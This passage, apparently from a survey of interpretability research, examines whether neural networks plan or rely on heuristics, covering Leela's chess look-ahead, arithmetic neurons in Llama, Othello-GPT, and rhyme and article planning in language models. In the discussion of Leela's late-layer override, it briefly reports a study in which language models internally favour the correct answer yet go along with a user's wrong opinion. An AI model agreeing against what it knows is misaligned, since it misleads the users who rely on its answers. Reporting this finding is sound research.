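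Leela found the first move in slightly more than half of the mates, and more often when the mate was deeper. Its estimated chance of winning averaged about 40% in the mates where it chose the right move, whatever their depth, and about 30% where it didn't. When White was far behind in material, the estimate dropped to almost zero even if Leela had chosen the winning move. p.b. concluded that deliberate calculation can't account for a substantial part of Leela's success in puzzles.

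The result on depth is weaker evidence than it seems. p.b. suggests that short problems have more surprising first moves because the composer has fewer later moves to make attractive. If so, depth is confounded with difficulty. Among mates from ordinary games, longer mates are harder for Leela. Miłosz and colleagues measured how often BT4 played every move of the solution correctly. The last row of the table gives an estimate of how often it found the first move, calculated by dividing each figure by the one for a mate one move shorter.

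| Player's moves needed for mate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solution correct | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |
| First move correct (estimate) | 99.9% | 98.9% | 93.7% | 83.3% | 75.2% |

The estimate assumes that the position after the first move and the reply is about as hard as an ordinary puzzle of the remaining length. It suggests that longer mates have harder first moves, in addition to having more moves to get wrong. First-move accuracy would fall with length if the network looked ahead, but it would also fall if the network relied on pattern recognition, because longer combinations have more conditions and each combination appears less often in training.

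A mate in five spans nine moves, counting both sides, which is beyond the seven that Cruz could trace in the older network. If BT4's look-ahead has a similar limit, it often finds the first move without looking ahead as far as the mate.

### Lucky first moves

Jenner replied that p.b.'s problems were probably so hard that Leela often got the first move right by luck, because the move looked natural for other reasons. The low winning estimates would then reflect those lucky guesses. Jenner and colleagues had tried to exclude such cases by discarding puzzles where the weak network also found the first move, but p.b.'s set had no such filter. p.b. had considered adding one but expected critics to say it selected positions where transformers do badly.

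If Leela estimated its chance of winning at 95% when it had looked ahead to the mate and 30% when it had not, an average of 40% would mean that it had looked ahead to the mate in about 15% of the problems it solved. The average is therefore compatible with look-ahead in some of these problems, but not in most. p.b. also found no large difference between the spread of the estimates in solved and unsolved problems, which makes a large group of confident solutions unlikely.

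Miłosz and colleagues found something similar in ordinary puzzles. They trained BT4 further through self-play without search, then examined positions where it had switched from the wrong move to the right one. The median difference between its estimated chances of winning and losing rose only from 0.02 to 0.08 or 0.10, depending on the version. So the network could start playing the right move with little change in this estimate. However, the estimate forecasts the result of the game, and many of these puzzles aren't forced mates, so it needn't rise to near certainty.

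One of Lin and colleagues' examples is harder to reconcile with reliable look-ahead. White can give checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen, but BT4 gave this move a probability of only 28.8%. When the researchers removed a white pawn on g2 that had no bearing on the mate, the probability rose to 91.7%. Looking one move ahead is enough to find the mate in both positions. But BT4 solves nearly all mates in one, so the example shows only that irrelevant features can affect its choice. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines cases in which the older network finds the right move in its middle layers and then overrides it.

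In the end, Jenner and p.b. agreed on a good deal. Jenner thought it quite plausible that only a small part of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead, and expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. p.b. accepted that the results also fit a network that relies mostly on pattern recognition, with look-ahead occasionally helping. They still disagreed about whether p.b. had ruled out a larger role for look-ahead, and about whether there is a point at which pattern recognition turns into search. p.b. expected a network that crossed such a point to lose much of its stored knowledge, as small networks sometimes do when they learn an exact rule.

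### A test with a different aim

p.b. proposed one more experiment, which is to train Leela further on help-mates. In a help-mate, the two players cooperate to get Black checkmated. The pieces move as usual, but Black now has to look for the moves that a normal player avoids. If Leela has a general look-ahead algorithm, it should adapt quickly, because only the choice of Black's moves has changed. If it relies on patterns from competitive games, many of them would be useless or misleading.

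Even p.b. expected the result to be hard to interpret. Jenner predicted that Leela would learn help-mates faster than a new network, but mostly because of abilities closer to pattern recognition, such as knowing what a checkmate looks like. So fast learning would not have settled their disagreement.

Nobody seems to have published this test. The experiments with the chess variant Horde also changed one side's aim, but they used a different network and did not train it on the new game. Miłosz and colleagues came closer in method when they trained BT4 further, though they kept the aim the same. The training mostly promoted moves that the network already rated highly. The two versions they analysed corrected none of the 390 positions where the right move had started with a probability below 5%.

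Help-mates would require a larger change, since Black's cooperative moves are often blunders that Leela would normally rate very low. Self-play would rarely include such moves, so training on it could fail even if the network had a good look-ahead mechanism. Training on solved examples would avoid that problem.

The test would also be more informative if researchers compared Leela with a copy in which they had disabled L12H12 and the other heads that seem to carry future moves. Both networks would still encode how the pieces move and what a checkmate looks like. Researchers could train both on new help-mates and on a task that needs no look-ahead, such as naming the pieces under attack. If the intact network needed far fewer examples to solve the help-mates, but the two learned the other task equally fast, the advantage would probably come from the look-ahead heads. That would make it much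 harder to explain those heads as detectors for patterns from ordinary games.

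## Heuristics that replace or override a learned algorithm

p.b. suspected that a large enough stock of patterns could pass for calculation in chess. Arithmetic allows a cleaner test of that idea, because short, exact methods for adding and subtracting exist and researchers can check whether a network uses one. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for such a method in four language models, concentrating on Llama3-8B. They found a collection of heuristics instead.

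### Subtracting with partial rules

Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block with thousands of neurons. At each token position, a neuron computes one activation from the information there, then adds a fixed vector, scaled by that activation, to the network's running result. A neuron can therefore act as a rule that raises the scores of certain answers when certain numbers appear.

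The researchers used prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers small enough for Llama3-8B to read each as a single token. Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, where the feed-forward blocks in the second half of the network produce the answer. The model needed only about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers to answer correctly.

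One neuron in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Other neurons respond to remainders or to patterns of digits. A simplified example, 226 − 68, combines the rule for 150 to 180 with two invented rules. The first is that the answer must end in 8, because 16 − 8 = 8. The second is that it must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by three, because 226 leaves 1, 68 leaves 2, and 1 − 2 = −1, which is 2 more than −3. If each rule gives one point to every number that fits it, only the correct answer, 158, gets three points.

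| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 168 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| 164 | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| 188 | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| 163 | yes | no | no | 1 |

Only 158 gets three points, although no single rule identifies it or performs the whole subtraction. The first rule requires only a rough estimate of the difference.

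Nikankin and colleagues wrote a program that compares the sums that activate a neuron most with the sums a given heuristic should cover. It classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation as heuristics. When they switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the sums it covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and accuracy on other sums fell less. Many answers remained correct, as one would expect if several rules support each answer. In Pythia-6.9B, they removed 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied to the sum, which brought accuracy close to zero. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons lowered accuracy much less.

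It is less clear how much of the models' arithmetic the heuristics explain. The paper's 96% figure measures how well a larger circuit, which includes the attention heads, preserves the right answer's score on sums the model already gets right, so it isn't the share of arithmetic due to heuristics.

The models' mistakes also fit the account, but only weakly. Sums that Llama3-8B got wrong had more applicable heuristic neurons on average than sums it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. The heuristics also did not replace an earlier algorithm. In Pythia-6.9B, they already accounted for most of the model's arithmetic performance at the earliest saved checkpoint where it was good at arithmetic.

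A rough size and a few remainders can identify a number exactly, so a network with reliable rules for every range and remainder would subtract perfectly. Such a set of rules would arguably amount to an algorithm. The models' rules have gaps, though, and nothing guarantees that the rules for a given problem will outweigh the support for wrong answers. Nikankin and colleagues point out that models that read numbers one digit at a time might work differently, since the methods people learn at school depend on separate digits.

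Heuristics can apply across different kinds of input. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as bare sums, word problems and Python code, and found a core of heuristic neurons used in all three formats. When a model solved a calculation in one format but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. The copied activations already carried the right answer, so this doesn't show that the failed run was close to producing it. But because heuristic neurons can be shared across formats, shared components alone are not evidence of a general algorithm.

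### An Othello board built from local rules

Nikankin and colleagues mention a similar result for the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, learned from lists of random legal moves to predict which moves are legal next. Its training data didn't show the board, yet probes could read from its activations whether each square was empty and, if not, which player held it. Editing this internal board changed the network's predictions to match the edited position.

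Researchers who examined the network's neurons in 2024 found rules for particular squares instead of the general rule for flipping discs after every move. One neuron follows the rule that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to the opponent. The neuron doesn't apply this rule to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. The rule is sometimes wrong, in which case later layers correct the result.

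Other neurons compute which moves are legal from the board state. The researchers counted 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. In three of the later layers, neurons that are each tied to a single move detected 75% of these patterns almost perfectly. Removing one such neuron usually lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5 percentage points, so most predictions seem to rest on several overlapping rules. The researchers couldn't rule out a compact algorithm working alongside the rules, but they thought it unlikely.

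A transformer's design makes local rules a natural solution. Othello-GPT finishes computing the board state in its later layers, so its early layers can't use that result when they process the next move. The model therefore has to reconstruct the board from the list of moves each time instead of updating the previous board.

The decodable board is therefore compatible with the local rules. The network represents the board and uses that representation, but decoding it with a probe doesn't show how the network computed it. Behaviour might not show this either, since an Othello transformer trained on synthetic games passed Vafa and colleagues' detour test almost perfectly.

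*Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) tests this distinction in a small transformer that calculates an answer from three inputs. If the network followed a step-by-step formula, it would combine the inputs partway through and pass the result on. The researchers patched the place where this intermediate result should have been and found that no combined signal from there affected the answer. The inputs mostly took separate routes and met only at the output. A reduced network that kept little more than those routes still got 93.4% of answers exactly right, compared with 99.8% for the full network.

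### Reading Leela's preferred move at every layer

In arithmetic and Othello, heuristics produce results that one might have credited to an algorithm. Jenner and colleagues report that Leela has some look-ahead, but that doesn't settle whether the network plays the move its look-ahead supports. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek investigated this in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* using the logit lens, a technique for reading a network's provisional answer before its last layer.

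The logit lens takes the activations after a chosen layer and feeds them to the part of the network that normally turns the final activations into move probabilities. This shows which move the network would play if all later layers added nothing. Leela rescales its activations inside every layer, so the researchers kept those rescaling steps and set the later layers' other contributions to zero. Unlike a probe, the logit lens requires no training, which is an advantage here because a readout trained to reproduce the final answer would tend to hide a different answer at an earlier layer.

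The provisional answers were meaningful. In a tournament between the layers, the moves read after layer 5 were rated 993, compared with 1082 after layer 10, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the full network. (Leela's 15 layers are numbered 0 to 14.) In puzzles, early layers often favour captures, and later ones shift to checks and less obvious moves.

The following table shows one puzzle in which capturing on f1 with the queen forces mate on the next move. Leela retreats the queen to c8 instead.

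| Probability after layer | 0 | 6 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1 | 45.7% | 47.9% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen retreats to c8 | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.07% | 2.4% | 37.0% |

### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the right first move ranks first after some intermediate layer but not in the output. They filtered the Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had, and also required Leela to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that Leela solved.

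An intermediate layer can also favor the right move for a bad reason. In the example, the queen capture already had a probability of 45.7% after the first layer, which is too early for much look-ahead. The right move is a capture in 78% of the forgotten puzzles, so an early bias toward captures would often favor the right move by luck.

The researchers therefore repeated the earlier look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. In 85.9% of the puzzles suitable for patching, damaging the activations on the follow-up move's destination square hurt the right first move more than 95% of similar patches to random squares did. Probes could read the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The attention head L12H12 again carried information from the follow-up move's square to the first move's square. In the queen puzzle, cutting that one connection reduced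 the right move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

These tests show that the information is present and has some effect, but not that it was the reason an earlier layer preferred the right move. A stricter test used 2,068 puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and in which the right move still ranked first after layer 13. Cutting the connection in L12H12 meant the move no longer ranked first in 29.9% of them. Also cutting a corresponding connection in another head raised this to 44.4%. Cutting the strongest other connection in each of the two heads instead gave only 7.5%.

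In roughly a third or more of these puzzles, finding the right move seems to have depended on the signals that Jenner and colleagues identified as look-ahead. The true share could be higher, because information about the follow-up can reach the first move's square by other routes. But p.b.'s objection still applies, since a detector for patterns spanning several moves could need the same connections.

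Leela's estimates of its winning chances complicate the claim that it had solved these puzzles internally. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the right move above the position after the move it chose. But before either move, its estimated winning chance averaged only 21.6%, compared with 63.0% in solved puzzles.

A low estimate could simply reflect that Leela is likely to play the wrong move. If *π*(*m*) is the probability of playing move *m*, and *V*(*m*) the chance of winning afterwards, a consistent forecast would be

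*V* = Σ *π*(*m*) · *V*(*m*).

In one puzzle, Leela assigns a rook sacrifice a probability of 31.6% and estimates a 99.5% chance of winning after it. It assigns a king move 53.0%, with a 0.9% chance of winning. Weighting the winning chances by these probabilities gives about 32% from these two moves alone, but Leela's estimate for the original position was 20%. If anything, that estimate should exceed 32%, because Leela learned it from games in which a search program chose the moves, and such a program would normally find the sacrifice. The estimate therefore doesn't seem to fully reflect that the position was winning, even though some of Leela's components favoured the winning move.

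Even so, most forgotten puzzles show the same internal signs of look-ahead as the solved ones. A wrong move is therefore weaker evidence than commonly assumed that a network lacks look-ahead, even when the puzzle is as basic as a mate in two, as about a fifth of the forgotten puzzles are. p.b. used wrong moves and low winning estimates in composed problems as evidence of how little Leela calculates, but some of those failures could have the same cause as the forgotten puzzles.

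### A late preference for safe play

About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% Leela replaces the right move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its last layers favour safety. To measure this, they took scores for features such as king safety and threats from Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine with handwritten rules for judging positions. For each layer, they calculated how much its preferred moves would change a score on average:

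Δ*c* = Σ *π*(*m*) · Δ*c*(*m*),

where *π*(*m*) is now the layer's probability for move *m* and Δ*c*(*m*) is the change in the score if that move is played. Suppose a sacrifice lowers king safety by 40 points and a quiet move raises it by 10. A layer that prefers the sacrifice by 80% to 20% has a Δ*c* of −30, and one that prefers the quiet move by 90% to 10% has a Δ*c* of +5. In Leela, the early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while the late layers gave increasing weight to protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

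To test whether the late layers' correlation with safe moves reflects a cause of the forgetting, the researchers steered the network. They calculated the change in activations that would make the full network give less weight to the opponent's threats, averaged it over ordinary positions, and added it after layer 13. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, this raised the share Leela solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, and failed 129 it had previously solved. With the same setting, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that weren't used to choose that setting. Adding random directions helped much less.

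Part of this success may come from steering merely making Leela more aggressive. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the right first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so more aggression alone would solve many of them. Steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles in which no layer had ever preferred the right moves, and these can't all be cases of recovering a forgotten answer.

Sandmann and colleagues measured how closely each of 31 chess features tracks captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Features that tracked these moves more closely tended to work better for steering, but three of the four safety features, including the opponent's threats, worked clearly better than this relationship predicted. Steering as early as layer 2 was almost as effective. In the forgotten puzzles that this early steering recovered, about three quarters of the right move's gain appeared only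 in the final layer. The early steering apparently weakened the later override rather than helping Leela find a better move sooner.

There is therefore good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the forgetting, though 71.7% probably overestimates how often it is the sole cause. The researchers haven't identified the components that implement the preference. They did locate much of the override in the last layer's feed-forward block, since the network still solved 63.4% of forgotten puzzles just before that block.

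### What training would have rewarded

Leela's policy learned from a search program, so Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on every forgotten puzzle to check whether it also preferred safe moves. On average, it put 93.1% of its visits on the right move, and that move received the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. Training on these positions would therefore have favoured the right move, so the policy's errors come from how the network generalises from ordinary positions.

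The last layer is still useful overall. The rating gap implies that the full network would score about 97 points out of 100 against layer 13. Even on the solved and forgotten puzzles combined, the full network finds the right first move in 23,601 cases, compared with only about 21,900 for the moves read after layer 13. A preference for safety can lose some brilliant sacrifices and still easily improve play overall by preventing unsound ones.

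In tournaments, Leela's search program corrects most of these errors. The table shows how many forgotten puzzles the search program solves when limited to a given number of positions, using either the network's normal move probabilities or those read after layer 13.

| Positions examined | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal output | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 99.1% |
| Read after layer 13 | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 99.3% |

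A network that acts without such a program has no comparable safeguard. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but they ran the look-ahead and steering experiments on only one network, so the cause could differ in others.

In some language models, but not all, a related pattern appears in which the internal signal favouring the correct response weakens in later layers. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applies the logit lens to prompts in which a user states a right or wrong opinion. In Gemma-2-2B-IT and Mistral-7B, the signal peaked in the middle layers, at 127% and 89% above its final strength, respectively. In Llama-3.1-70B, it was strongest in the final layer. Researchers therefore need to test each network for an override, and even where one occurs, the overridden answer may come from stored knowledge instead of an algorithm.

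### Measuring how much each mechanism contributes

Finding look-ahead in Leela doesn't show how often look-ahead determines its move. The figures for forgotten puzzles don't measure this either, because the researchers selected positions where look-ahead was likely and Leela's output was wrong.

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a way to estimate such shares. Researchers write down several candidate algorithms and use activation patching to check whether the network's output changes as each one predicts. A program then assigns inputs to the algorithms, requiring each algorithm's predictions to be accurate enough on the inputs assigned to it. The remaining inputs go to a trivial model that explains nothing. If look-ahead covered 40 of 100 positions and a heuristic covered another 45, the combined explanation would cover 85%.

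No published study seems to have done this for a planning network. Leela would also be a difficult case, because the method assigns each input to one candidate mechanism. In a forgotten puzzle, look-ahead may promote a move that a preference for safety then demotes. One could instead draw ordinary positions at random and, in each, separately block the look-ahead connections and cancel the late shift towards safety. Each mechanism's share would be the fraction of positions where its change alters the chosen move, so a position could count towards both.

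## Planning in language models

Leela chooses each move in a single forward pass. A language model runs one forward pass for every token it writes, and each new token becomes part of the input to the next pass. It could plan inside its forward passes, where activations might represent a word it will write later and influence the words leading to it. A reasoning model could also plan in the text it writes before answering. Written plans are easier to study because researchers can read them, but the text may not determine the answer.

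### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, completes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise, writing a sensible line and choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

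The researchers had trained a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward blocks using 30 million features, many of which stand for a single word or idea. This let them trace which features activate which others. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

The second network is only an approximation, so the researchers tested this account by changing activations in the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead. The words in the middle of the line changed too. The "rabbit" features had been promoting features for comparisons, which led to the word "like". In another test, they suppressed the features for both candidate words and added one for "green". This changed the last word only when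 they did it at the line break.

They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line ending in "light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The mention of a meadow clearly sets up "green", but the line no longer rhymes. Either the model doesn't check whether a planned word fits the rhyme, or the injection was too strong for such a check to matter. The edits are good evidence that a planned word guides the line, but they don't show that the model predicts how several possible lines would turn out and picks the best.

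The examples also don't show how often the model plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. The method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those.

### Writing "an" because of "accountant"

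Hanna and Ameisen, in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned the rhyme result into a definition of planning that requires both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, a representation inside the model causes it to write a particular word later. In backward planning, that representation also causes the model to write words that lead up to the planned one. Suppose a model has read "The capital of Texas" and already represents "Austin". That representation may cause it to write "Austin" two words later, but there is no backward planning, because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

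This definition requires less than full planning, because the model needn't compare alternatives or predict anything beyond its own text. It describes something closer to looking ahead along a single continuation.

Their main example is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an accountant". The article comes first, but the right article depends on the noun. In Qwen-3 14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, this happens in three steps:

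1. At the word "is", features for "accountant" become active.
2. They activate other features that promote the word "an".
3. The model writes "an", and "accountant" follows.

To test this, Hanna and Ameisen set the "accountant" features to zero in cases where a model had correctly chosen "an", which made "an" less likely. Where a model had wrongly preferred "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely. The same changes had almost no effect for nouns that take "a". English uses "a" far more often, so a model can get those nouns right by defaulting to "a", and only nouns that take "an" can show whether it is planning.

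The features for "accountant" might promote "an" directly, through a learned association between the two words. When the researchers froze all the other features so that only this direct route remained, the effect became much weaker. The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, but that explanation fits another of their tasks less well. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model has to write "is" because the answer will be 1. Smaller models could work out the number but still wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog".

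The ability grew with size across the Qwen-3 family:

| Parameters | Writes "an" where needed | Features for the planned noun |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never | Seldom active |
| 4 and 8 billion | Sometimes, and more often in the larger model | Far fewer active when the model gets it wrong |
| 14 billion | In over 80% of cases | Many active, whether right or wrong |

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to reward planning. During this training, a model predicts each next token of an existing text. If it predicts "a" where the text has "an", the noun is still predicted from the text's "an", so the mistake doesn't make the noun harder to predict. Reinforcement learning on a model's own writing could reward planning more, because a bad early word then stays in the text.

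### How far ahead models prepare a rhyme

The same models planned much less when writing couplets. Qwen-3 14B rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme. It usually began the second line without preparing for a particular ending. Near the end of that line, features that mark this position made the model attend back to the end of the first line, retrieve the sound to match, and choose a word.

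Hanna and Ameisen then swapped the rhyme features at the end of the first line for those of another rhyme. The 14-billion-parameter model switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, so the features affect the last word. To test whether the model had also adapted the rest of the line, they removed the last word from both the original line and the line written under steering, and let the model choose it again while steering towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about as often in both cases, so it had apparently not adapted the rest of the line.

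A few exceptions occurred over short distances. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a word such as "night" became active early enough to produce a phrase like "in the night". When the researchers activated such features in the middle of children's stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a fitting phrase around the word.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and called this kind of planning universal. Their method needs no second network. They average a model's activations over many first lines with one rhyme, subtract the average for another rhyme, and add 1.5 times the difference at a single token. After a line ending in "brick", Gemma2 9B, an open Google model, described a house "enduring every trick". When steered towards words rhyming with "pain", it wrote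 "enduring sun and rain" instead.

To test for backward planning, researchers deleted the first line and the final word, then asked the model to complete the rest. If the model still tends to follow "And stood for years, enduring every" with words like "trick", the line itself leads towards the rhyme. In all the models, the intended rhyme appeared more often than chance, and it appeared about as often after lines steered towards a new rhyme as after ordinary lines.

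Both groups tested Qwen-3 models, so the choice of models can't fully explain their disagreement. Part of it probably comes from the tests. A line can beat chance in Maar and colleagues' test even if only its last word or two prepare for the rhyme. They found two attention heads in Gemma2 9B that carry the rhyme forward, and these mostly affected word choice towards the end of the line. The poem's subject could also help a line beat chance. First lines ending in "night" are often about darkness, and a second line about darkness may lead the model to "light" without it planning for the sound. The steering vector is an average over such lines, so it could carry some of that subject matter.

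Maar and colleagues also steered models towards "heart" instead of "eye" as the answer to a question. All 23 models then wrote "a" more often and "an" less often before the noun. This is less demanding than choosing the right article unaided, which the small Qwen-3 models never did when it was "an". The average activations used for steering might also encode the article directly, rather than through the noun.

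The two studies together suggest that many models choose the last few words before a rhyme to lead up to it, but evidence that they shape the whole line this way is much rarer.

### A readable rhyme that most models don't use

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked where in the text a model stores the rhyme. They trained probes to predict the last word of the second line from the activations at the line break. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, these probes clearly did better than probes at the first word of the new line. On its own, this result might suggest that all three models store a plan at the line break, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to.

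The researchers then used activation patching. In one pair of prompts, the first line ended in "fright" or "fear". They ran the model on the "fright" version and replaced the activations at one token with those from the "fear" version. The table shows how often the second line rhymed with the replacement word when they patched every layer.

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
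|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models Ma and Rui tested, only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. The others continued to rely on the word "fright" itself. The figures come from only five pairs of prompts, but the gap is very large. Maar and colleagues likewise found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma2 9B, a model Ma and Rui didn't test.

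A probe can succeed where patching fails because attention copies information between tokens. The line break comes right after the rhyming word, so its activations pick up some information about that word, which a probe can find. If later tokens get the rhyme from the original word, patching the copy at the line break doesn't change the rhyme.

This also means that Maar and colleagues' result that steering at the last word works in every model isn't enough to show that the models have a plan at the end of the first line. Changing the activations for "brick" to resemble those for "pain" is a lot like changing the first line, so a model would write a suitable second line even if it had no plan at that point and looked back for the rhyme whenever it needed one. Such a model could still prepare its words in advance without storing a plan, by working out the likely ending afresh at each token.

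In Gemma-3-27B, information about the rhyme moves to the line break around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. Replacing the outputs of the top one, two or three heads had almost no effect, so a search that patched one head at a time would have missed the mechanism. Replacing the outputs of all five produced the other rhyme in up to 57% of cases, compared with 63% for replacing all the line break's activations at the best layer.

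Future words can also be predictable for reasons unrelated to planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output far in advance, although the model only needs to add two each time. The same problem affects *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026). Yan and colleagues asked two models for 60 random guesses of people's heights and predicted later guesses from earlier activations. The predictions were most accurate for the nearest guesses and improved as the list grew. They interpret this as planning that strengthens as a model reads more of its own text. But they always took the model's most likely token, which can make a long list fall into a regular pattern, and they didn't change the activations to see whether the guesses changed.

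### Planning in one program and improvising in the next

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in Gemma-2-2B. They count a feature as planning if it promotes a word the model will write later, and if suppressing it early changes the next token, changes something between that token and the later word, and removes the later word. If the feature matters only immediately before that word, they call it improvisation.

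Given the carrot line, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met the conditions for planning. Features for the sound of the rhyme and for compulsion (the man "had to" grab the carrot) seem to have combined at the last word to produce "habit". We therefore can't tell from a successful rhyme alone whether a model planned it.

The researchers also examined 60 short Python exercises that the model could solve. They could classify 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and found no clear rule for which method the model would use. One exercise asks for the largest number that a list of digits can form. A feature for "sort" was active before the model wrote its first word of code, "digits", and the program later sorted the digits. When they suppressed that feature, the model began with "max_num" instead, did not sort the digits and failed the exercise.

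Another of their examples is less convincing. The exercise asks for the *n*-th tetrahedral number, which is *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. Nainani and colleagues trace the plan to write the final 2 back to a feature at the word "find" in the instructions. Suppressing that feature did change the program, but "find" apparently comes before the instructions mention tetrahedral numbers. A language model's activations at one word can't depend on later words, so the feature can't have been a plan for this formula. Their method may also miss real plans, because it examines only part of the network. The split of 13 to 11 could therefore be off in either direction.

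An earlier version of the model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 improvised exercises but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. The researchers still found signs of planning in it, sometimes towards a wrong answer, and concluded that the later training refined planning but did not create it. The comparison favours the later model because the researchers had kept only exercises that the later model could solve.

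### Written reasoning compared with systematic search

A reasoning model has more room to plan in its text, where it can write down an option, follow it for several steps, reject it and return to an earlier point. In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) compared such text with systematic search. They call an exploration systematic if it reaches a solution, every step is legal, and every step either helps to find a solution or rules something out.

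In one study, six models, including o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, had to solve tasks with known solution methods and write each step in a fixed format so that a program could check it. The models skipped options, returned to the wrong point after a dead end and repeated attempts they had already made. Asked to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8, one model repeatedly tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which is 19, before it found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). Another cycled through the same two ideas 90 times until it ran out of tokens.

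Lu and colleagues measured coverage by asking six models for every distinct ordering of a list with repeated items. The list A, A, B has three orderings, but the number grows quickly with length. As the number of orderings grew, all six models eventually found a smaller share of them, and the smaller models declined sooner.

Their mathematical model explains why an unsystematic search can look reliable on small problems. A problem has *d* yes-or-no decisions and *m* solutions, and *q* is the chance that the model doesn't skip a branch at a decision. The chance of finding at least one solution is then

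1 − (1 − *q*^(*d*−1))^*m*.

With *q* at 0.95 and four solutions, the model succeeds 99.9% of the time with 5 decisions, 85% with 20, and 29% with 50, even though the quality of its search is the same in each case. The formula treats the solutions as independent, so it would overestimate the success rate if several of them lay on the same branch.

These results describe models from the first half of 2025, and later models have solved far larger planning problems. Listing every ordering, like solving the Tower of Hanoi, also tests whether a model can follow a long routine carefully more than whether it can plan. A good planner rarely needs every solution, and skipping unpromising branches is often sensible. The repeated attempts are better evidence against systematic search, because they use tokens and can't reveal anything new.

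### Deep lines that hardly affect the move

Even an orderly written search matters only if the model acts on its result. Chen and colleagues tested this in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, using a two-player game of four-in-a-row in which pieces can go anywhere on a board of four rows and nine columns. They had 27 models play each other and analysed 9,696 reasoning texts from the 14 models whose full reasoning they could read. They used GPT-5 to convert each text into a tree of the moves and replies in that text.

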